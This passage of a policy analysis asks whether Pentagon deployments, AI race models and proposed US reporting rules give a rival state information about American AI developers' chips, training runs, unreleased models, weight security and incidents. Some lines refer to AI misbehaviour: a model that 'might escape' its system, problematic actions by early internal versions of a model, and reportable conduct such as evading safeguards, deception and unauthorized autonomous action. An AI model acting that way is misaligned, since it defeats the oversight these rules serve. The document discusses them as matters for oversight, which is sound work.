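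Inference matters because current models can reason at length before they answer, so a developer can get better results from the same weights by letting them reason longer, without new training. A rival that knew the training compute exactly would still need to know how much compute the developer could devote to reasoning about a hard problem. A developer that used twenty thousand chips on one question might get a better answer than any paying customer has seen.

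Some of the most worrying uses of AI may need little compute. Avellar and Grunewald make this point about developing weapons of mass destruction, and they treat checks on compute use as one of several layers of protection.

A rival would therefore need reports on capability as well as compute. Test scores have weaknesses too. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation to be at an early stage, and a score covers only one model at one time under one set of conditions, so it can't reveal a much larger model that is halfway through training. Compute is a crude measure, but inspectors can count chips, and a big training run occupies them for months. A rival with both kinds of report can check one against the other. If a developer reports ten times as much compute as last year but only a slightly better model, the rival has good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

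### Why the best unreleased model matters most

Developers time model releases for reasons of price, safety and competition, so the best model on sale may be months behind the best model they have internally. If that gap is eight months and a rival's best model is four months ahead of the one on sale, the rival will believe it leads when it is four months behind.

Baker and colleagues give further reasons why a verifier can't rely on testing public products. Harmful uses may never involve the public version, as when an organization uses its own copy for cyberattacks or risky research. A dishonest developer might recognize the verifier's questions and have the model give reassuring answers. Testing a model's behavior also doesn't show how the developer trained it, or whether someone later removed its safeguards.

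The developer can also use its unreleased model to build the next one. A company whose researchers have a better model than their competitors do may pull ahead faster, and the products it sells would not show this. Access like METR's, which covered whole companies and did not depend on a product launch, comes much closer to what a rival state would want than any amount of outside testing.

### Could this knowledge make things worse?

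*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which better information can make a rival less calm. The argument so far has assumed that it makes a rival calmer.

In the race model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects the outcome more than skimping on safety does.

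Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in three situations: when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; when each team knows only its own; and when everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
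| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is always safest, which is why the paper concludes that information increases danger. But developers already know a good deal about their own models, so total ignorance is hardly an option now, and the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Openness is more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, and safer when both are lower.

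Openness about capabilities is harmful when the race is close. If every team's capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is also weak.

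In this model, a race is most dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm a rival by showing that there is no secret lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 1 a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and at m = 6 it gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

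Open information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In one plotted case, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, open information becomes riskier at about m = 6. Below that, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm when others discover they are close. Even close rivals cut fewer corners when luck plays a larger part, because doing so then improves their chances less.

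Frontier AI may be on the dangerous side of that line. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and the path ahead is clear, and developers now improve their AI systems largely by refining and enlarging what already works. But both models of the race assume a single endpoint and one winner. If each new system gives an advantage only until a competitor catches up, there is less to gain from rushing recklessly near the end.

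In the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, both openness and secrecy sometimes sped up a race. When the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, in full view of the world, the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. But secrecy also let Nikita Khrushchev boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do little to test it. The missile case does suggest that making a claim nobody can verify may be worse than saying nothing.

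It is also uncertain how a state would react to learning that it is behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows it is far behind tends to compete less. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports nearly the opposite among human participants, who could choose unsafe development even when it put them at substantial risk and they were not unusually risk-seeking. Hostility may explain part of the difference. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind but only moderately hostile avoids using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. The United States and China may well be hostile enough for that to apply.

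The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not let competitors watch each other and change course, which is an important part of AI development. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes this criticism of the 2013 model, where teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who wrote that paper, have since studied a race in which competitors can respond. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

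The firms can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each knowing that if it speeds up, the other will too. This threat works only if they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time L, until it deploys them. If safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. With safety research at half of full speed and models hidden for six months, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress. If firms had to reveal their internal models within a month, it would gain two weeks.

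When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however quickly they learn about each other. When the risk is very high, they can sustain restraint however slowly they learn, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that races undetected. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if they learn quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

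In this model, openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains a stable outcome however long the delay. The model assumes that a hidden system does no harm and has no use until its owner deploys it. METR's findings suggest this assumption is too optimistic. If an internal system can already cause harm or speed up research, a long delay is probably worse than the model implies.

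The models thus differ most on whether to share test results for the best unreleased model. Fudenberg and Koh provide the strongest argument for sharing them, and for doing so quickly. The work of Armstrong and colleagues provides the strongest argument against, at least between hostile states that are nearly level. The same objection applies to sharing the number of chips and the size and end dates of training runs, because a rival can estimate progress from them. It is weaker here because chips are harder to hide than test scores, so a rival will often have a rough idea already. Emery-Xu and colleagues support sharing any of these when one side is clearly ahead or when luck still matters a lot.

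The objection hardly applies to information about how companies oversee the AI systems they use internally. A rival can learn that people monitor a company's AI agents and can shut them down without learning who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety. Developers on both sides already run powerful systems internally, so each government has a stake in the other side's precautions, whoever is ahead.

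## How much of what a rival needs does a defense deployment reveal?

The table compares what officials learn from a classified deployment with seven things a rival state might ask about. Officials can fully learn only one, the capability of models already released, and a rival can learn most of that by buying the commercial version.

| What a rival wants to know | Does deployment reveal it? | Why |
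|---|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | Not at all | Officials see only the chips that serve the government, and a cloud provider may own those |
| Chips in use | Partly | Usage records cover the government's own requests and nobody else's |
| Training runs under way | Not at all | Developers train their models in data centers outside the classified network |
| Capability of released models | Fully, for the models the department runs | Officials can test these as much as they like |
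| Capability of unreleased models | Partly | The developer's best model is at least as good as the one it delivered, but may be far better |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Assessors examine the government's copy and the cloud that holds it, but not every other copy |
| Incidents | Partly | Developers must report intrusions that affect protected defense information, but probably not accidents in their own laboratories |

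### Two thousand chips out of 100,000

Suppose the invented developer with 100,000 chips uses 2,000 of them to process requests from the classified network, and the department keeps a perfect record of every request. Over 90 days, this record would cover 4.3 million of the developer's 216 million chip-hours, or 2%. It would cover none of the developer's training, because those 2,000 chips only run a finished model.

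The other 98,000 chips could complete the training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the last section in 92 days instead of 90. Officials cannot explain 98% of the chip-hours here, and a developer that could not explain 5% already had room for a substantial hidden run.

Usage records from a defense deployment are not enough to estimate the developer's total number of chips. A developer with 10,000 chips and one with a million could each set aside 2,000 for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's usage records would look the same for both.

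Even 2% may be too high, because the 2,000 chips may belong to Amazon rather than the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has committed up to $50 billion to computing infrastructure for the US government, and it offers other companies' models in its government regions. If the chips are Amazon's, the department's records cover none of the developer's own chips.

The department could raise the percentage by buying more of the product, but four gaps would remain: officials can't see the program that made the product, the product arrives late, only some developers have contracts, and military work tests only some of what a model can do.

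### A finished product

A deployed model stays the same until the developer replaces it, but the development program behind it keeps changing. That program includes training runs in progress, failed runs, experiments with new methods, and the staff's use of models that nobody outside the company has.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives an unusually detailed look at such a program. It describes how an internal model proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI assigned groups of AI agents to different versions of the problem. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available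 during the work.

The Navier–Stokes work alone used about 130 billion tokens of output. All GenAI.mil users together received about 50 billion in the portal's first five months, by the first section's rough estimate of 50 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

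Even complete Pentagon records would contain none of this. Officials with a copy of the same model on a classified network would not have learned what 10,000 copies could do as a group unless they had the chips to run that many and thought to try.

Outsiders who study a deployment closely may still learn only about the customer. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a summary of the May agreements on its website. It lists the eight companies, the Impact Levels, the intended uses and the 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil. A Chinese official who read it would know which American companies were working with the Pentagon, but not what those companies were training.

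### From the laboratory to the classified network

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the military to get new models faster. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) advised contractors that they would probably have to supply new models promptly.

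The 30-day target is measured from a model's public release, so a developer could use the model in-house for a year, give it to the Pentagon on the day it went on sale, and still meet the target.

Results since January have been mixed. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). OpenAI's models have taken longer. Amazon began offering all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) to its commercial customers on July 9 (Amazon, 2026). Terra and Luna reached GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work, 46 days later. AWS's announcement, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), did not include Sol, the version for advanced reasoning, and described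 Terra as performing at the level of the older GPT-5.5.

Those examples mostly concern unclassified systems, and dates for classified networks are harder to find. Amazon opened its model service in a cloud region for secret work on November 22, 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025). The service started with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, about eight weeks after Anthropic released the commercial Sonnet 4.5. In the spring of 2026, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office told Federal News Network that the department wanted to bring more models to GenAI.mil at IL6 and IL7 as well as IL5. The two models added in August were at IL5.

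Part of the delay comes from adapting the models. Vincent calls the versions the department was bringing into service in September "military-tuned". Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on ChatGPT Mil, the version for GenAI.mil, began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it launched on August 31. A former defense official called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find computing resources, sort out users' security conditions and anticipate what people will ask for, while two agencies check the result.

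The department can shorten all of these delays, as it apparently did with Gemini. It has much less control over how long a developer keeps a model to itself before release.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company made an early version available to its own staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It announced the model 42 days later but offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Because there was no public release, Hegseth's 30 days did not begin. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone when it announced the model, and the Pentagon had deployed it on the last day allowed, the military would have received it 72 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

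OpenAI's models followed a similar course over the summer. Around the start of August, the company reported that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had each been open for at least a decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the computing cost at roughly $2,000. By the time Amazon's customers got GPT-6 Astra on September 8, OpenAI had a better internal model, which had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had started training that model on August 28, three days before the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil, presumably building on earlier training. It announced the Navier–Stokes result the same day Amazon began offering Astra, and called the new model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

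The announcement came eleven days after that training began. A government receiving monthly reports on the 15th could have read about the model on OpenAI's website a week before its next report was due.

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of similar results, again from an internal model. In December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes that four-dimensional spaces can take. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes the disproof. So in this period a foreign government could learn more about OpenAI's strongest model from the company's own posts than the Pentagon could from running ChatGPT Mil. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and its Navier–Stokes post gives the number of agents and tokens but not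 the size of the training run or the number of chips.

A lag of two or three months matters because US experts quoted in the Inquirer's report put China six months or less behind in the most advanced models. Mythos was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, which is about a quarter of a six-month lead. If the invented developer used a new model in-house for 60 days before releasing it, and the Pentagon took the full 30 days to deploy it, another 90-day training run could finish by the time officials had the first model on their network.

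### Developers without a contract

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the companies that reached agreements in May as "eight of the world’s leading AI companies". The list includes Google and OpenAI but leaves out Anthropic and Meta, so two of the four developers in METR's study of internal AI systems have no agreement of this kind.

Anthropic's absence has little to do with the quality of its models. MeriTalk reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the break with the company, said, "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War". In the same appearance, he called Mythos a "national security moment". According to the Inquirer, the National Security Agency, part of the department, kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own defenses and look for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently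 departed official said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

This exception narrows the coverage gap only slightly. The NSA can learn what Mythos does to a computer network, but an experiment by one agency is a weak basis for asking the company about its next training run. The department's own record of how Claude was improving also has a break. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that the department had allowed six months to phase Claude out of its classified networks. After that, officials could add no new versions to the record.

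The government can also run a model without a direct deal with its maker. For example, Amazon offers Meta's Llama in its government cloud regions. An agency that uses Llama this way can test it thoroughly, but its contract may be with Amazon, in which case Meta has promised the agency nothing.

Even if Washington gave Beijing a complete and honest account of all eight companies, Beijing would still want to know about Anthropic, especially after reading that American spies consider its model too valuable to give up. Michael told reporters that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week", so a list of contractors that covers every leading developer this year might miss one next year.

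### What military work tests

Most of the Pentagon's users need help with paperwork. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official told Nextgov that staff might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Someone could read a million such conversations without learning whether the model can do original mathematics, because users doing this work don't ask it to do any.

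The classified networks handle more demanding work, such as analyzing intelligence and suggesting targets. But a rival may worry most about whether AI can speed up the development of better AI, and hardly anyone at a military headquarters needs a model for that. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could compress two years of AI progress into one and concluded that it could not, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this judgment partly on a survey of its own staff, who had used Mythos for their research, and the Pentagon has no comparable group of users.

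The January strategy makes this gap wider than necessary. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Officials can use these figures to decide which tools to keep paying for, but a model that writes good travel orders could score well on all three measures regardless of its other abilities.

Cyber operations are the main exception. When the NSA tests whether Mythos can break into a well-protected foreign network, it measures one of the abilities that a rival fears most. So the military probably knows a great deal about how dangerous the model is in this one field, but it could hardly share the results without revealing which networks it had tried to enter.

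### Why a lower limit reassures nobody

Test results from a deployed model give officials the same kind of lower limit on the developer's hidden models that a rival gets from testing commercial products:

best internal model ≥ delivered model ≥ what users get out of it

The amount of work officials get done with AI on government systems can badly understate what commercial AI can do. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes there was enough for work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government systems, such as having no way to build agents on GenAI.mil. (The department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, so the official may have meant agents that can work inside other programs.)

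A lower limit on capability is most useful to a government that might otherwise dismiss the technology. It can't reassure a rival that fears a secret lead, because that requires an upper limit. If a delivered model solves 60% of a set of hard problems, the laboratory's best model may solve 61% or 95%. Tests of later versions will raise the lower limit, which may alarm the rival, but they can't show that nothing better exists.

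Officials could try to estimate the hidden model's capabilities from the trend in released ones. That works when progress is steady. But Anthropic found that Mythos's gains were above the previous trend, so a forecast from earlier Claude models would have been too low for the model that mattered most.

Without an upper limit on a rival's capabilities, people rely on rumor, even inside the industry. OpenAI began its mathematics effort on September 1 after hearing that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It later traced the rumor to Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, but they had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI had overestimated what a competitor had done, and it responded by putting thousands of agents on the problem.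 Governments have more at stake than developers do, and less technical knowledge for judging such rumors.

### Incidents inside the company

The department learns of some incidents, mostly ones that affect its own systems, through its contracts and security rules. While preparing a model for GenAI.mil, the NSA also looks for ways that attackers might get into the system "or the model might escape it", in Nextgov's words. That work could warn officials of a problem before it becomes an incident, but only on the government's network.

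The accidents that worry a rival may happen long before a model reaches a defense deployment. Anthropic's system card describes problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos, and faults the company found in its safety processes after it started using the model. No military deployment could have revealed these, because the versions involved were never meant for customers. The public learned of them because Anthropic decided to publish them, about six weeks after internal use began.

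### Security, and why it stays secret

A rival has good reason to care how well American developers protect their weights, because criminals or a third country could steal a dangerous model and use it against the rival. Officials who approve a service for government use learn something about this risk.

However, they learn this about only one copy. OpenAI's GPT models received approval in June 2026 for Impact Levels 4 and 5 within Amazon's service in GovCloud, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The approval does not cover OpenAI's own laboratory, where the unreleased models are.

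A thief needs only one copy of the model. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 1% for the government's copy and 10% for a copy in the company's own data center. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Making the government's copy perfectly safe would lower this only to 10%. The vetting for a facility clearance helps a little more because it covers the company's owners and managers, but a company with trustworthy managers can still have a badly protected data center.

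Even if Washington knew all of this, it would be reluctant to share it. A security report on model weights lists the weaknesses that assessors found, which would help someone plan to steal the weights. The government that Washington would be trying to reassure may also be the most likely thief. The Inquirer's report describes two campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids.

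Describing a developer's security can weaken it, which is not true of most of what a rival wants to know. Telling Beijing how many chips a developer has doesn't change the number, but explaining how the developer guards its weights makes those protections easier to evade. The more detail Washington gives, the less true its assurance that the weights are secure becomes. Summaries carry some of the same risk. A poor grade for one company would show a foreign intelligence service which company to target first, and so would leaving one company ungraded when all the others received good grades.

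## Do government testing and new reporting rules supply the missing information?

Government testing and new reporting rules supply some of the missing information, mainly about security and accidents. Bills before Congress would make AI contractors report to the Pentagon on how they guard their models and what has gone wrong with them. Government testers already see some models before the public does. But no published federal rule makes an American developer report how many chips it has or what it is training. President Biden ordered such reports in 2023, President Trump ended them in 2025, and the European Union requires part of the same information.

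### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require large AI contractors to report regularly to the Secretary of Defense (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would report on their security practices, who has access to their model weights and training, and "concerning" behavior by their models. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model.

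The Senate's draft of the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy and spending limits, already contained similar language. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes, word for word, the passage on new regulations that Vincent quotes from the Banks-Gillibrand bill. The deadlines differ somewhat, as Section 1634 gives companies 72 hours to report anything that presents "an acute national security risk" and has no seven-day category.

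Section 1634 applies to contractors whose AI deals with the department total at least $100 million. The contractor must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years, or use a model from a company that has. The section would therefore cover firms that sell someone else's model. If Amazon supplied Meta's Llama under a large enough contract, Amazon would have to report on Llama, and the Secretary could require Amazon to get the information from Meta. This would provide information about developers that have no agreement of their own with the Pentagon. It would provide little information about Anthropic, because the department has moved most of its classified work off Claude.

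The dollar threshold is also ambiguous because Section 1634 does not define "total value". A company that had received $30 million under one of the July 2025 awards, which have $200 million ceilings, could argue that it was exempt.

The reporting duty most relevant to a rival's questions would require contractors to describe the military and security-related capabilities of the "most powerful" models "developed, controlled, or used by such contractor in the performance of a contract". If "in the performance of a contract" applies only to "used", OpenAI would have to report on the best model it has developed, even if nobody outside the company has seen it. If it applies to all three verbs, OpenAI would report only on models it uses in Pentagon work, which officials can test for themselves.

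The narrow reading seems more likely. Elsewhere in the section, the drafters wrote "developed, controlled, or used by the contractor" without mentioning a contract, so they presumably had a reason to add the extra words here. The Secretary would probably settle the question in regulations, which are due 180 days after the act becomes law, and would also decide which capabilities count.

The duty to report concerning behavior is broader. It covers a materially increased capability for cyber offense, evasion of safeguards, deception and unauthorized autonomous action, and it is not limited to models the department uses. A developer whose unreleased model broke into another company's network during a test would probably have to report it, which current rules do not require.

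Section 1634 treats training only as something to protect. Companies would report who can access their training infrastructure and whether anyone had tampered with training data or with checkpoints, the saved copies of a model partway through training. They would therefore have to report a training run that was sabotaged, but if a run went smoothly, they would not have to report its existence, the number of chips used or the end date. The hypothetical developer could start and finish its 90-day run between two truthful certifications without disclosing it.

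The sponsors' purpose explains much of this. They want to keep American secrets from China, so they have little reason to collect facts to share with it. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needed "visibility" to stop insider threats. In an interview described in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he raised concerns about Chinese nationals who work in those labs. Section 1635 of the same Senate bill would bar technology suppliers that do business in countries such as China from giving companies there early warning of security flaws.

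### S. 4656 and the House proposals

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on June 2, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656. It has no dollar threshold and would apply to any company that develops or supplies a frontier model for the department. The Secretary would decide which models count as frontier. The department would include a reporting clause in new contracts starting 30 days after enactment and add one to existing contracts within 90 days. Under section 1634, a company makes its first submission with its bid, and the section sets no such deadline for existing contracts.

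S. 4656 would give contractors 72 hours to report theft of model weights, foreign attempts to access their systems, compromised suppliers and tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report vulnerabilities and concerning behavior. The requirement would cover any model a contractor has developed or trained, including unreleased models.

Gillibrand's list of concerning behavior includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", which is missing from section 1634. A company would have to report this ability only if it had not already disclosed it to the department. After the first report, the company would have to send updates when "material new information" became available, and would have some freedom to decide what was material. Officials might learn that a model had begun to do AI research but then hear little about how fast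 it was improving.

Like the Banks-Gillibrand bill, S. 4656 does not require companies to report amounts of compute, or the size or dates of training runs. Companies must identify the "training, fine-tuning, evaluation, or deployment environment affected", but only when they report an incident.

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted part of what Senator Gillibrand wanted. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), published by her office in June, lists a duty to report attempts to steal or compromise AI models among her successes. She voted against the bill because of its total cost and the Iran war, but the committee passed it 18 to 9.

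The House proposals would give officials less information. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment on the same subject as section 1634, but it would not require companies to report anything. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Secretary would issue voluntary guidance on insider threats, assess the risks within a year, and send Congress a report by July 2028. A House subcommittee also proposed a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). That program covers AI within the department, so it would mostly improve officials' knowledge of their own systems.

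The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text, and they could change or drop section 1634. If the section became law at the end of December, the regulations would be due at the end of June 2027, and the first company reports would come after that.

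### Duties the Pentagon already has

The defense act for fiscal 2026 is already law, but it places most of its AI duties on officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain the main ones in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Section 1533 requires a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing the department's AI models, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. The framework must cover "development documentation", which officials could interpret to include training compute.

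The record would still cover only models in service. The assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and they exclude research systems that have not entered operational use. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The National Security Agency's experiments with Mythos could easily fall outside the rule for that reason.

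Another section, 1513, requires security standards for companies that develop or host AI for the department. Officials must weigh the benefit of these standards against the harm of slowing development. The standards could make model weights more secure without giving the government any new information about training.

Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to forecast where advanced AI is heading, in the United States and among its adversaries, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee could clearly use facts about chips and training runs, but it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe also give it no power to demand a developer's records. Its members will probably rely on company briefings and intelligence reports. As of June 30, there was no public sign that the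 committee had met.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) gave the Secretary of Defense and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". If the revisions work, officials will test models from more developers, and sooner after release. Faster purchasing would not by itself give them any information about the next training run.

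### Testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's announcement, the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their public release.

Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. Military work hardly tests AI development, so CAISI's testers can fill a gap there. They also deliberately try to find the most a model can do.

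CAISI's testers can learn no more about a developer's chips from a finished model than the Pentagon can. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer also decides which model to hand over and when. Testing therefore gives the government a better lower limit on what the developer can do, somewhat earlier than Pentagon use would.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Suppose the invented developer uses a new model in-house for 60 days and then releases it. With the full 30 days of early access, officials would first see the model on day 30 of its internal use. If they waited for a Pentagon deployment that just met Hegseth's target, they would see it on day 90. The order could let officials see a model up to two months earlier, but only if the developer intends to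 release it. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could comply fully without giving the government access to it.

The government has used more pressure than "voluntary" implies. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. Officials who can delay a release can ask for almost anything in return, including training records, so they may know more than any published rule suggests. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A rival government therefore cannot tell what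 Washington has learned this way and would have no reason to be reassured by it.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 may eventually let outsiders see much more. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Anthropic and Meta are among them, although neither has one of the May agreements with the Pentagon. An auditor with free access to a company could count its chips, read its training logs and ask about its unreleased models.

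Whether the auditors do any of this will depend on standards for internal controls, which are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies must have hired their auditors. A typical audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so an auditor could give a company a clean report without recording the size of any training run. It is also unclear how much of the auditors' findings the government will see.

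Some rules outside defense cover how AI companies use their own models internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This comes closer to a regular report on internal use than any of the defense bills, but the developer makes the assessment, and the summary goes to a state agency.

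A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. Another bill, H.R. 9477, would have the department use capability thresholds to decide which developers must report incidents, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Neither duty appears to depend on a defense contract, so both could apply to a company that the Pentagon refuses to buy from. But these duties too cover incidents, which do not include ordinary training runs.

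### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came much closer to a rival's questions. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report:

- training under way or planned for models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences
- who held the weights of such models, and how the company protected them
- the results of safety tests
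- the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second

The invented developer's run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been well above the reporting threshold for training. Its 100,000 chips had a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would have just reached the threshold for clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report such activities every quarter, including those planned for the next six months. Under this rule, officials could have known about the run before it started, much as the Helsinki signatories were to be told of military exercises before troops moved.

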